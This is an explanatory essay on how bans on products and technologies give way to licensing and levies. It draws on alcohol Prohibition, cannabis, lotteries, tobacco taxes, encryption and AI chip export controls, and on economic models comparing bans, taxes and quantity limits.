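# When bans on a technology give way to licensing and levies

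## Bans, licenses and levies: what the terms mean

Governments sometimes ban a product or activity and later allow it again, subject to conditions or charges. The United States did this with alcohol in 1933. American states have since done it with lotteries, sports betting and cannabis, and the federal government did it with exports of strong encryption in 2000 and with some AI chips bound for China in January 2026. Other bans have lasted for decades without much trouble, and a few governments have banned a trade they had earlier allowed. Some legislators and campaigners now want to ban the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Any guess about whether such a ban would last or turn into a system of permits and fees has to start from the earlier cases.

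Comparing those cases takes some care with words. "Legalization" in particular covers arrangements that have little in common.

### From the strictest rule to the loosest

A ban, or prohibition, is a rule that makes it unlawful to supply, use or develop something. Most bans have an exemption, a narrow class of users, products or purposes that remains lawful. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a United Nations treaty, outlaws the production and sale of cannabis except for medicine and research, according to *Growing ganja permission*, a paper on Thailand's cannabis law. Heroin is about as close to totally banned as anything in American law, but researchers can still obtain drugs in its legal class for federally approved clinical studies, as Jonathan Caulkins, a drug-policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, writes in his survey *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives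 to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets* (2025).

A moratorium, or pause, is a ban meant to last until a set date or until a stated condition is met. While in force, it can be as strict as any other ban. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing such projects.

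Under a presumption of denial, a company may apply for a license, but officials normally refuse it. The US Commerce Department applied this policy to exports of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China until January 2026.

In a managed market, supply is legal but runs through a state monopoly or a small number of tightly controlled sellers. In the Canadian province of New Brunswick, the government handles all alcohol sales. Caulkins notes that a legislature could similarly leave cannabis production to nonprofit groups or a public monopoly, so that nobody with a profit motive pushes heavy users to buy more. Skolnick (1988), in *The Social Transformation of Vice*, repeats E. B. White's Prohibition-era joke that Washington should nationalize the speakeasies and pay for enforcement out of the profits.

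A license is conditional permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids. Hairdressers and taxi drivers need a license in many American states, and anyone who meets the conditions can usually get one.

The loosest arrangement is a levy alone. A levy is any compulsory payment on a permitted activity, such as an excise tax, a fee, a tariff or a share of revenue. A recent example is the 25 percent duty President Trump imposed on imports of certain advanced chips, alongside the January 2026 change to the chip export rules (the law firm Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026).

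A fine differs from a levy, even when the amounts are the same. The legal scholar Robert Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, gave the distinction its standard names: people pay a price for doing what the law permits and suffer a sanction for doing what it forbids. In practice, people treat some fines as prices. *Prices and Sanctions?*, a teaching page from Living Economics, compares two traffic fines. Many drivers treat a parking ticket as the cost of a convenient spot, but hardly anyone thinks of a drunk-driving fine that way, though both acts are illegal. A state lottery is less a levy than a managed market in which the government is the seller. Skolnick separates lottery profits from taxes because nobody has to buy a ticket, and some politicians of the 1980s liked lotteries for that reason.

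Both of these looser arrangements give the government a stake in the trade. *Regulation of the Gaming Industry Across Time and Place* (2017), a research brief from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, calls this a conflict of interest because the state needs the industry to do well for the revenue but also has to restrain it.

Most writers on vice policy group together the policies that fall between prohibition and unrestricted sale. In *Taxation, Licensing, and Advertising Controls*, the economist Jim Leitzel (2010) classes taxes and licenses together as less restrictive than prohibition. These policies can be ranked by strictness only roughly. A tax can be heavy enough to stop a trade, and Congress used one to suppress cannabis in 1937. The strictness of a license depends on who has to hold it. A rule that makes each buyer get permission can be stricter than a state monopoly open to any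 adult. When The American Prospect (1992) listed ways to supply drugs legally, it put use through a doctor as the strictest, followed by government stores, private shops with restrictions, and unrestricted sale.

### When a license works as a ban

The same statute often both bans an activity and provides for licensing it. A legislature prohibits the activity, then gives an agency discretion to authorize it case by case, on the agency's terms. Ruhl and Biber (2014), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, call this the permit power, and respond to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who had attacked it as an enormous power for the state to hold. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review each other's work, they define a permit as administrative action that allows conduct the law would otherwise prohibit. In a shorter version of the article, Biber and Ruhl (2016) note that the Administrative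 Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, defines "license" broadly enough to include a registration, a charter, a membership and even a statutory exemption.

The text of a licensing law may reveal very little about how strict it is, because that depends on how often the agency grants licenses. If the agency always refuses, the license requirement is a ban, and the agency can end that ban by granting licenses, without any change to the underlying prohibition.

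The license requirement for sending an H200 chip to China stayed the same on January 15, 2026, but the review policy changed. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, moved applications that meet its conditions from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change took effect on the day of publication, and the law did not require the bureau to ask for public comment first. The bureau estimated that it would receive about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval. That figure is a forecast made for a paperwork calculation and deserves little weight, but the reasoning behind it is sound. A low count of refusals is therefore poor evidence of a lenient regime, since few companies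 apply when they expect to be refused.

Agencies and legislatures can get the effect of a ban by other means. No federal law forbids Americans to eat or sell horse meat. Caulkins explains that the government instead cut off the money for inspecting horse slaughterhouses. The permit still exists on paper, but there is nobody to issue it, and a slaughterhouse cannot operate legally without passing inspection.

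### Legalizing supply and decriminalizing use

Caulkins defines an illegal market as transactions between willing buyers and sellers where the law can punish at least one of them for taking part. "Willing" excludes fraud and coercion. The law sometimes forbids nearly everyone to trade a good, as with heroin. More often it forbids only some people to trade it. A hospital may buy cocaine as a surgical anesthetic, and a patient may buy a prescribed opioid from a pharmacy, but the patient commits a crime by reselling the pills to a friend. Sometimes the law forbids only payment, as with human organs, which people may give but not sell. By Caulkins's definition, an unlicensed hairdresser also works in an illegal market. A licensing system replaces a ban on everyone with a ban on everyone who lacks a license, so some illegal market can survive.

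A government can lift the penalties on one side of a sale and leave them on the other. Legalization of supply makes production and sale lawful, while decriminalization usually means only reducing or removing criminal penalties for users. Eleven American states decriminalized marijuana in this sense between 1973 and 1978 by cutting the penalties for possessing small amounts (DiChiara and Galliher, *Dissonance and Contradictions in the Origins of Marihuana Decriminalization*), but selling it remained a crime.

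Caulkins argues that it is mostly wrong to see decriminalization as a halfway step to legalization. Possession accounts for the majority of drug arrests in many places, so decriminalization might cut arrests by more than half. But it would leave supply in criminal hands, and if users felt safer and bought more, the illegal market could grow. Decriminalization also need not lead to legalization. By his account, gambling stayed decriminalized for decades before states legalized it.

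Writers do not use "decriminalization" and "legalization" consistently, which makes older literature hard to read. Ronald Bayer (1991), in *The Great Drug Policy Debate*, found that reformers used "decriminalization" in three senses. Some meant an end to prosecuting users and small street dealers, others meant handing the problem to doctors, and a third group meant a regulated market like the one for alcohol. Usage still varies. Caulkins lists South Africa among the notable cannabis legalizations, while *Finally Freed*, a review of cannabis in that country, describes recreational sale there as still illegal, which in theory leaves users to grow their own.

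Legalizing supply can take several forms, which the American scholars Jerome Skolnick and John Dombrink sorted in a 1978 article, "The Legalization of Deviance." Caulkins draws on their scheme. "Nullification" removes a ban without putting any rules in its place. Courts can do this by striking down a law, as Canada's Supreme Court did with prostitution laws in 2013, though Parliament made buying sex a crime the following year. The "commodity model" puts the newly legal product under the rules that already govern similar products. The "commercial service model" adds rules written for that product alone, such as a special excise tax. The remaining form requires every seller to hold a specific license.

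Many American states, for example, once banned the sale of raw milk and have since allowed it in some form. A state that repealed its ban and wrote no new rules would have nullified the ban. If the state applied the ordinary hygiene rules for dairy products, it would follow the commodity model. A tax or a warning label for raw milk alone would make it a commercial service, and a permit for each farm would make it a licensed trade.

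### What counts as a transition

In the cases that follow, a transition means that supply that had been unlawful becomes lawful, subject to conditions or a charge. This excludes pure nullification, which comes with no conditions, and the decriminalization of use.

Caulkins counts at least five ways a prohibition can loosen: legislatures change the law, voters change it by initiative, courts strike it down, the authorities lack the capacity to enforce it, or they stop caring. Only the first three change what the law permits. A seller whom the police ignore has no license to lose, pays no levy on the trade, and can be prosecuted as soon as a new police chief decides to enforce the ban.

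The Netherlands is the best-known borderline case. Dutch authorities have tolerated the sale of cannabis in coffee shops since the 1970s but kept the bans on growing and wholesaling it, so the shops had no lawful supplier. This toleration is not a transition, but the recent trial that lets shops in some municipalities buy from legal, regulated growers is a small one. Similarly, US states that license cannabis growers and shops have made a transition, while the federal government has kept its ban but chosen not to enforce it against companies that follow state law.

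A decision not to enforce a rule can also be less legally secure than it looks. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from earlier that year on worldwide exports of advanced chips, but it did not repeal the regulation. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until the department submitted it to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, expects little practical effect because the auditors cannot make the department enforce anything. Exporters still have to plan around the unenforced regulation because it has not been repealed.

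Some of the largest changes in how people live under a ban happen through neglect, so leaving these cases out of the definition makes those changes appear to happen later than they did.

### Consumer goods and technical capability

Most of the good evidence concerns things that people consume. Caulkins complains that far more has been written about drugs and alcohol than about anything else, and he warns against generalizing from one market to all others. He notes that some bans cause no conflict. The United States, for example, prohibits walk-behind lawn mowers that lack an automatic cut-off, and no criminal organization has moved in to sell them.

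Another reason to be careful is that encryption, computer chips and biological research are not vices. Skolnick defines a vice as conduct that a person may enjoy and deplore at the same time, and argues that this ambivalence makes attitudes to vice unstable. Gambling became respectable partly because most Americans gambled or knew someone who did, and marijuana gained acceptance once middle-class students smoked it. It's hard to see a data-center chip gaining acceptance this way. Few people ever handle one, and the government restricts it because of what a rival state could do with the computing power.

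The two kinds of ban probably face different pressures too. With alcohol or gambling, a government gives up forgone revenue, the tax it would collect if the trade were legal. With a technical capability, officials also have to worry about foreign availability, meaning how easily buyers can get the same thing from suppliers in another country. Either pressure can affect either kind of ban, and the chip case involves both. Still, lessons from alcohol and gambling bans need a separate argument before they apply to laboratories and chip makers.

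The main cases and their dates are as follows.

| Case | Ban or pause | Lawful supply or activity | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, United States | 1920–1933 | State licenses, state stores and excise taxes, from 1933 | Consumption |
| State lotteries, United States | 1890s–1964 | State-run lotteries, from 1964 | Consumption |
| Sports betting, United States | Federal law, 1992–2018 | State licenses and taxes, from 2018 | Consumption |
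| Cannabis, United States | Federal, from 1937 and still in force | State medical exemptions from 1996; licensed shops for all adults from 2014 | Consumption |
| Cannabis, Thailand | Until 2022; non-medical use restricted again from 2025 | Open sale, 2022–2025 | Consumption |
| Lawn darts, United States | From 1988 and still in force | None | Consumption |
| Strong encryption, US exports | Tight licensing until 2000 | Export after technical review, from 2000 | Capability |
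| Advanced AI chips, US exports to China | From 2022 | Case-by-case licenses for some chips, from January 2026 | Capability |
| Recombinant DNA research | Voluntary pause, 1974 | US federal research guidelines, 1976 | Capability |
| Risky virus research, United States | Funding pause, 2014–2017 | Case-by-case review, from 2017 | Capability |

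## Why enforcing a ban can cost more than collecting a tax

A ban and a tax can both reduce consumption by making a product more expensive. The government collects the price increase from a tax, whereas the increase from a ban pays for what sellers do to avoid prison and compensates them for the risk of imprisonment. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) formally models this contrast, with illegal drugs as the main example.

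### What buyers pay for under a ban

The model has many competing sellers, all with the same constant cost per unit. Competition pushes the price down to that cost, so anything that makes selling more expensive raises the price by the same amount. For a banned good, the price works out as

P = (c + A)(1 + v) + vF

Here c is the cost of supplying one unit legally, and A is what the seller spends per unit on avoiding the police. Besides hiding places, A includes the added cost of being unable to sue over broken contracts and of using inefficient production methods, which illegal firms often choose because efficient ones are easier to spot. F is the punishment per unit, expressed in money, and v is the odds of capture, meaning the chance of getting caught divided by the chance of getting away.

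Suppose a product costs $10 to supply legally and sellers spend $2 a unit on concealment. The police seize one shipment for every four that get through, and the punishment is equivalent to $20 for each unit seized. The price comes to $20. Of the extra $10, $2 covers concealment, $3 covers replacing seized goods and $5 covers the risk of punishment.

Whether total spending then rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. If the quantity falls by less than 1 percent, demand is inelastic, and buyers spend more in total on a smaller amount. Becker and colleagues warn that nobody has reliable elasticities for illegal drugs, because data on prices and quantities are scarce. Existing estimates vary a lot but cluster around −0.5. People with an addiction may respond more to price over the long run than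 over a few months.

The table starts from 100 units sold at $10, for total spending of $1,000, and doubles the price.

| Elasticity | Units sold at $20 | Total spending | Part above the $10 legal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71 | $1,414 | $707 |
| −1 | 50 | $1,000 | $500 |
| −1.5 | 35 | $707 | $354 |

At an elasticity of −0.5, half of the $1,414 that buyers spend under the ban pays for the goods themselves, and the other $707 pays for risk and concealment. A $10 tax would produce the same price, the same sales of 71 units and the same spending, but the second $707 would go to the treasury. Supplying the product would therefore use up $707 worth of resources under the tax, compared with $1,414 worth under the ban. The ban uses up more resources than were used before it, to supply less, and police, courts and prisons add to that cost.

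Fines would narrow the cost gap between a ban and a tax by bringing the government some revenue. Becker and colleagues doubt that fines alone would be enough, because many illegal sellers cannot pay large ones and the state then has to imprison them.

With these numbers, enforcing a ban is worthwhile only if a unit does more than $20 of harm to other people, twice its value to the buyer, even if policing costs nothing. At an elasticity of −0.5, cutting sales by one unit from the free-market level makes buyers spend $10 more in total, and in this model suppliers use up all of that money. The lost unit was also worth $10 to whoever would have bought it. By contrast, any harm to others justifies some tax, if the tax costs nothing to collect and a dollar of revenue is worth a dollar to society.

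This argument assumes that more enforcement raises prices, which is less certain than the arithmetic. According to *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy*, there is some evidence that restricting supply raises a drug's price once purity is taken into account, but little evidence that arresting dealers or seizing drugs has a lasting effect on supply. Shortages such as the one of heroin in Australia in 2000 were temporary, and their causes are unclear. Britain has some of the cheapest heroin and cocaine in Europe. This evidence weakens the case for more policing of an existing ban. It is less relevant to whether the ban itself raises prices, because sellers without access to courts, banks or ordinary factories have higher costs even when the police are not very active.

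The other weak step is the assumption that people want a product just as much when it is illegal. Some presumably stay away because of the law, or because they would not know where to buy. Becker and colleagues concede that the evidence on this is unclear, and the size of the effect matters a great deal. Suppose illegality alone puts off 30 percent of the remaining buyers in the example, so that sales fall to about 50 units instead of 71. To cut sales that far through price alone, the government would have to raise the price to about $41 by putting a tax of $31 on a product that costs $10 to supply.

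### When the tax exceeds the cost of evading it

Illegal sellers can avoid a $31 tax. If the legal product costs $10 a unit before tax and policing makes untaxed supply cost $20, any tax under $10 leaves the legal product cheaper, and illegal sellers go out of business or become legal ones. With a higher tax, the untaxed product is cheaper and the illegal market returns alongside the legal one.

Becker and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that the government can raise the penalties for untaxed sales until illegal supply costs more than the taxed product, however high the tax. Since nobody would then sell illegally, the state would only have to pay the fixed cost of keeping the threat credible. By this reasoning, a government could use a tax to raise the price above its level under the ban and reduce consumption further. The proof depends on the government being able to set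 whatever penalties and chances of capture it needs.

Australia charges a federal tax of about A$1.50 on each cigarette, or A$30 on a pack of twenty, according to The Straits Times' *Australian state cracks down on illegal tobacco shops as nicotine use surges* (2026). *Excise revenue collapse backs federal budget into a corner* (2026), on the commentary site MacroBusiness, reports that the tax has risen 28 percent since 2023 while revenue from it has collapsed.

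*The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, an opposition party report by the Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, collects official estimates of how much tobacco is illicit. The tax office put the share at about 25 percent in 2023–24 and warned that its method might be missing a lot. The government's illicit tobacco commissioner estimated 50 to 60 percent for 2024–25, with A$7.7 to 11.8 billion in unpaid tax. The national statistics bureau later estimated 69 percent for a comparable period. The methods differ, so the three figures do not show how fast the market grew, but even the middle estimate means that most tobacco smoked in Australia is untaxed. The border force said that it "can't seize this problem away", though it made 23,097 detections and seized 2.53 billion cigarettes in 2024–25.

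Australians disagree about whether cutting the tobacco tax would stop the illegal trade. One Nation, a right-wing party, has proposed cutting it by 75 percent, and the Liberals by 80 percent. *A levy on the poor* (Martin and Jegasothy, 2026) also calls for rethinking the tax to stop the violence between tobacco gangs. *Lowering tobacco tax for dummies* (Chapman, 2026) dismisses both parties' proposals as commercially illiterate, and Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won't Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026) argues that other countries have found better solutions.

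An 80 percent cut would still leave about A$6 of tax on a pack of twenty, which smugglers would not pay. Whether buyers would return to legal shops depends on how much the risk of seizure and arrest adds to smugglers' costs, and nobody knows that figure well. Smugglers also now have suppliers, shops and regular customers, so a tax that was once low enough to keep the illegal market small may be too high to shrink it now. Licensed cannabis sellers in the United States face a similar problem with untaxed growers.

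### When a ban is easier to police

A shop selling cigarettes in Sydney is not suspicious in itself, so an inspector has to find out whether somebody paid the tax on them. If all cigarettes were illegal, the sale alone would prove the offense.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue for bans and other limits on quantity on the grounds that these can be easier to enforce than taxes. Their example is Sunday liquor sales. A special tax on these sales would let people who badly want a bottle pay extra for it, but shops would have a reason to record Sunday sales as Saturday ones, and an inspector would have to go through the books. Under a ban, the inspector only needs to drive past and see whether the shop is open. Neighbors and competitors can also report an open shop, but they couldn't tell whether it had paid its taxes.

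In the model, an enforcer gains something from each conviction, such as a promotion, and pursues a case only if that gain exceeds the cost. Say the gain is worth $10 and proving a case in court costs $6. Finding out that someone has not paid a tax costs another $8, while spotting a violation of a ban is free. The enforcer will pursue a banned sale, at a cost of $6, but not an unpaid tax, at a cost of $14. The tax is therefore useless and the ban works, although the ban also stops sales that would do more good than harm. If the gain rose to $15, the enforcer would pursue both, and the tax would be the better policy because the valuable sales could continue. If the gain fell to $5, neither rule would have any effect.

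Glaeser and Shleifer argue that larger rewards for convictions also encourage enforcers to bring bad cases, and that simple rules make it easier for judges and superiors to check enforcers' work.

Becker and colleagues think that the argument overlooks how heavily governments usually have to spend to find illegal production and punish the people behind it. This seems right for drugs, because the buyer and seller of heroin both try to hide the sale, whereas an open liquor store is visible from the street. A ban's enforcement advantage over a tax is largest when the activity is hard to conceal and no legal trade gives it cover. Exemptions weaken that advantage because officials then have to check whether a seller had permission, which is about as hard as checking whether someone paid a tax.

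### When a fixed quantity beats a price

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), defended quantity limits on different grounds. He set enforcement aside and assumed that producers obey whatever rule they face. The regulator's difficulty is ignorance. It has to fix either a price (such as a tax) or a quantity before it knows how much compliance will cost. His result is

Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

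Δ is the expected advantage of setting a price over setting a quantity, so a negative value favors the quantity. The variance σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each extra unit does less good than the one before. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive. Weitzman applied this to desirable goods, so for pollution the "good" is clean air or water.

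The sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″. With σ² = 4 and C″ = 1, a steep marginal benefit slope of B″ = −3 gives Δ = −4, so the regulator should set the quantity. A gentler slope of B″ = −0.5 gives Δ = +1, so the regulator should set the price. More uncertainty about costs widens the gap between the two instruments but doesn't change which is better, and with no uncertainty they perform equally well. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect Δ, provided it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs.

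When a regulator charges a price for an activity, producers decide how much of it to do, so the quantity changes if their costs differ from what the regulator expected. This flexibility is useful when a bit more or less damage hardly matters, because producers with high costs can do less and those with low costs can do more. It is dangerous when damage rises sharply past a threshold. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Suppose that happens at 100 tons, and a regulator sets a fee that it expects will hold factories to 90. If cleaning up proves more expensive than expected, the factories may pay the fee and release 110 tons, making the river unfit for swimming. A limit of 90 tons would have prevented this, at a higher cost to the factories.

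The same rule can favor a price. Newell and Pizer applied it to greenhouse gases in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* and found that a price would yield several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. Climate damage depends on the stock of gas in the atmosphere, which one year's emissions change only slightly, so an extra ton this year does about as much harm as the ton before it.

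Weitzman's result is a better argument for a cap than for a ban. A ban is a quantity limit of zero, and zero is the right number only if the first unit does more harm than good, or if the threshold is so close to zero that no positive limit is safe, as some advocates of a ban on frontier AI fear. Otherwise the result favors a limited number of licenses. A cap also loses its main advantage, certainty about the quantity, if people evade it. Weitzman acknowledged in a footnote that enforcement could matter, using the example of mines that leak pollution into nearby streams. Officials can hardly measure the seepage, but they can easily check whether a mine has installed the required equipment. He thought a price would be at a disadvantage there, for much the same reason Glaeser and Shleifer later gave.

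### Do bans make products stronger?

In the models above, a unit does the same harm whether it is legal or not. Critics of drug policy often say that prohibition makes each unit more harmful. In a 1986 essay, the activist Richard Cowan called this the "iron law of prohibition", meaning that the harder the police crack down, the more potent the drugs become. Thornton (1991), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, used it to explain why the alcohol market moved from beer and wine toward spirits under Prohibition.

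The usual explanation for why banned drugs become more potent is that smugglers want compact goods. Peterson and Wood (2023), in *The Opioids of the Masses*, connect this to the Alchian–Allen effect, in which a fixed charge on every unit makes the better or stronger version relatively cheaper. If a weak bottle costs $2 and a strong one $6, the strong one is three times as expensive. If smuggling adds $6 to each, they cost $8 and $12, and the strong one is only one and a half times as expensive. Peterson and Wood therefore predict that stricter enforcement will keep pushing up the potency of illicit opioids.

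The logic is sound, but it doesn't depend on a ban. A tax of $6 a bottle would have the same effect, whereas a tax on alcohol content would avoid it. Not all the costs of a ban have this effect. Seizures take a share of whatever the smuggler is carrying, so they raise the costs of weak and strong products in the same proportion.

The evidence that bans push suppliers toward more potent products is mixed. Caulkins accepts that bootleggers found whiskey easier to smuggle than beer, but he thinks compactness is only one influence on potency and not always the main one. Suppliers dilute heroin well before it reaches the street. Much of the fentanyl entering the United States comes in counterfeit pills that weigh 100 or 120 milligrams and contain about 2 milligrams of the drug. In Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023), he argues that traffickers who cared about bulk would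 press the pills after crossing the border.

That is good evidence against the claim that smugglers always choose the most compact product. It is weaker evidence that bans had nothing to do with fentanyl's arrival, because a trafficker who dilutes fentanyl still starts with far less material than one who ships heroin. Other advantages may have mattered more. Sarah Mars, a drug researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, told Undark that fentanyl is cheap to make and doesn't depend on poppy fields or the weather.

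Legal cannabis is harder to reconcile with the iron law. Caulkins notes that the potency of seized marijuana, measured by its main psychoactive compound, THC, never exceeded 5 percent before 2000. Soon after legalization, flower in licensed shops was routinely labeled above 20 percent, and some extracts reached 90 percent. Seizures and shop labels are not quite comparable, and the figures are more than a decade apart. But Aziani (2026), in *On Reuter’s contribution to the drug policy debate*, reports that the drug-policy scholar Peter Reuter and colleagues also found that legalizing cannabis for profit raised production and potency and lowered prices. Sellers in a legal market can make a product stronger because customers want it that way.

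There is better support for a weaker version of the idea, that a ban on one substance can send people to a more dangerous one. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, a 2026 study of deaths in the United Kingdom, found that after a general ban on new synthetic drugs, users of the banned stimulants appeared to return to cocaine, and deaths involving cocaine rose sharply. German researchers saw a similar return to older drugs after a 2016 law. Compactness does not explain this shift, since cocaine was already illegal. The ban had made one group of stimulants harder to get while a more dangerous one remained available. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but deaths in one country cannot show how many would have occurred without the law.

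Some defenders of the iron law of prohibition now make weaker claims for it. Leo Beletsky, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that revived the idea for opioids, calls it a useful rule of thumb and "not an ironclad law". On this evidence, a government choosing between a ban and a tax cannot assume that either will produce the milder product.

### Who has the power to change the law

Governments have kept many bans that fail the test set by Becker and colleagues, so cost alone cannot explain why bans end. Their model assumes that the government maximizes social welfare, and they do not try to explain where its preferences come from. They briefly acknowledge that the war on drugs may instead reflect the power of interest groups.

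Reuter describes an American drug policy that survives although nobody likes it. Critics call it too punitive, racially unjust and very expensive, yet reformers have had to fight hard for even modest reductions in sentencing disparities. In his account, little had changed except the rhetoric and some hope of better access to treatment. The $707 in the worked example helps explain why the policy survives. Under a ban, nobody can lobby openly to collect that money as tax revenue or legal profit, because neither exists yet. A treasury short of funds or a company hoping for a license may see the opportunity, but it can act only if it has enough influence over the legislature to get the law changed.

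The same interests then shape what replaces the ban. Weitzman worried that an executive agency with the power to set prices, although more flexible than a legislature setting quantities, would be more likely to give in to special interests. Voters and legislatures made most American cannabis laws, and business benefited from those too. Caulkins finds that the forms of legalization that succeed politically in the United States have lower taxes and fewer rules than public-health experts would choose. In the theory, a tax can cut drug use more than a ban by keeping the price above its level under the ban, but the price fell in the American states that legalized cannabis for profit.

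## Lost revenue and failed enforcement: alcohol in the United States, 1920 to 1933

The United States banned alcohol nationwide in January 1920 and lifted the ban in December 1933, when the federal government was badly short of money. Accounts of the repeal often attribute it to lost tax revenue. Other explanations also have good evidence, and the votes in Congress and the states help show how much each can explain.

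### What the ban covered and who enforced it

In December 1917 Congress sent the states the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting intoxicating liquor. Nebraska completed ratification in January 1919 as the thirty-sixth state to approve it, and the amendment took effect a year later. It did not forbid drinking or define "intoxicating". In October 1919 Congress overrode President Wilson's veto to pass the Volstead Act, which set the limit for intoxicating liquor at 0.5 percent alcohol. The low limit surprised many people, including some supporters of Prohibition who had expected the ban to cover only spirits, according to *The politics of beer* (Poelmans, Dove and Taylor, 2017).

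The act exempted alcohol prescribed by doctors, wine for religious services, alcohol for industrial use, and homemade cider and fruit juice, which tended to ferment. People exploited all of these exemptions. In *From Prohibition to Regulation*, Levine and Reinarman (1991) describe self-certified ministers and rabbis handing out large quantities of "sacramental" wine, and dealers diverting alcohol meant for medicine or industry. California growers planted thick-skinned grapes that could survive the trip east in refrigerated boxcars. Wholesalers in Chicago and New York bought the grapes straight off the train and resold them in immigrant neighborhoods, where families made wine for themselves and often for sale.

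Gangs dominated the trade in Chicago and a few other big cities, but most suppliers were small, so closing down any one of them made little difference. They ran stills in basements and sheds, drove carloads of liquor back from Canada, or brought it in by lobster boat.

The amendment gave Congress and the states concurrent power to enforce the ban, but states did not have to use it. New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923 and Maryland never passed one, which left enforcement there largely to federal agents. According to Thornton's Cato paper, the federal Prohibition Bureau's annual budget rose from $4.4 million early in the decade to $13.4 million by the end of it. The larger sum was about a third of one percent of federal receipts in 1930. Local police, many of whom drank, were rarely eager to make up for the limited federal effort.

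### How much Americans drank

Nobody kept sales records for an illegal product, so economists have to estimate drinking from the harm it did. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, used statistics on mortality, mental health and crime. Typical series include deaths from cirrhosis, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis and arrests for drunkenness. Economists measure how such a series moved with recorded consumption when alcohol was legal, then use that relationship to estimate consumption under the ban. For example, if a 10 percent fall in drinking normally went with a 5 percent fall in arrests, a 35 percent fall in arrests under the ban would suggest that drinking fell by about 70 percent.

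Alcohol consumption is estimated to have fallen to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level when Prohibition began, then risen to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years.

Arrests for drunkenness and deaths from cirrhosis are both imperfect measures of drinking. Arrests depend on how much attention the police give to drunkenness. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, and its death rate depends on the age of the population as well as its drinking. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that the cirrhosis death rate averaged 7.3 per 100,000 during Prohibition, against 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But the rate had been falling since 1908 and had nearly reached its low point by 1919, before the national ban began. They estimated that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 percent, whereas some earlier writers had credited it with halving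 them.

State bans don't explain much of the earlier decline in drinking. Thirty-one states had one by 1918, but more than half the population lived in the others, and many of the state laws were weak. Alabama, for example, let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. Wartime grain shortages and higher alcohol taxes probably contributed more. The severe recession of 1920 and 1921 may then have made the national ban look more effective in its first years than it was. Boston University's *POV* suggests that drinking recovered partly because people could afford illegal liquor again once the economy picked up in 1922.

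The ban still made a difference. In a supplement to *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (2016), the economist Camilo García-Jimeno compared American cities between 1911 and 1919, when only some states were dry. Arrests for drunkenness in dry cities fell further when the neighboring states were dry too. A neighboring state's ban should not change how much people want to drink, so the most likely reason is that liquor had become harder to get.

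Levine and Reinarman compiled historical estimates of how much people drank, measured in gallons of pure alcohol a year for each person aged 15 or over.

| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1925 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 1930 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 1945 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

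The whole decline in drinking was in beer, which is bulky, spoils quickly and needs large tanks to make. Americans drank slightly more spirits under the ban than before it. Estimated total alcohol consumption in 1925 and 1930 was about 60 percent of the 1915 figure, close to Miron and Zwiebel's estimate. Both sets of estimates rely partly on death and arrest records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

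### The revenue argument

Before 1913 the federal government relied mainly on customs duties and liquor taxes for revenue. Liquor taxes supplied about a third of its revenue in the decades before the First World War, according to *The Price of Prohibition* (Boudreaux and Pritchard, 1994). The temperance movement had sought a ban since the middle of the nineteenth century, but Boudreaux and Pritchard think Congress could not afford one until it had another source of money.

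The income tax gave Congress a source of revenue other than alcohol taxes. Congress introduced the modern version in 1913, and receipts from taxes on personal and corporate income rose from $125 million in 1916 to $360 million in 1917 and $2.3 billion in 1918, when they made up almost two-thirds of all federal revenue. Congress passed the law behind the 1918 increase in October 1917, with a fairly accurate forecast of what it would raise, and approved the Eighteenth Amendment two months later.

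The Great Depression then sharply reduced federal revenue. Adjusted for prices, income-tax receipts fell by 60 percent between 1930 and 1933, and by 1932 total federal receipts were 42 percent below their 1930 level. The Democratic platform of 1932 called for legal beer "to provide therefrom a proper and needed revenue." Jouett Shouse, president of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, predicted that legalization would bring in at least another billion dollars in taxes. In 1934 a leader of the repeal side in the House said repeal would have taken at least ten more years without the revenue argument. Liquor taxes rose from 2 percent of federal revenue in 1933 to 9 percent in 1934 and 13 percent in 1936.

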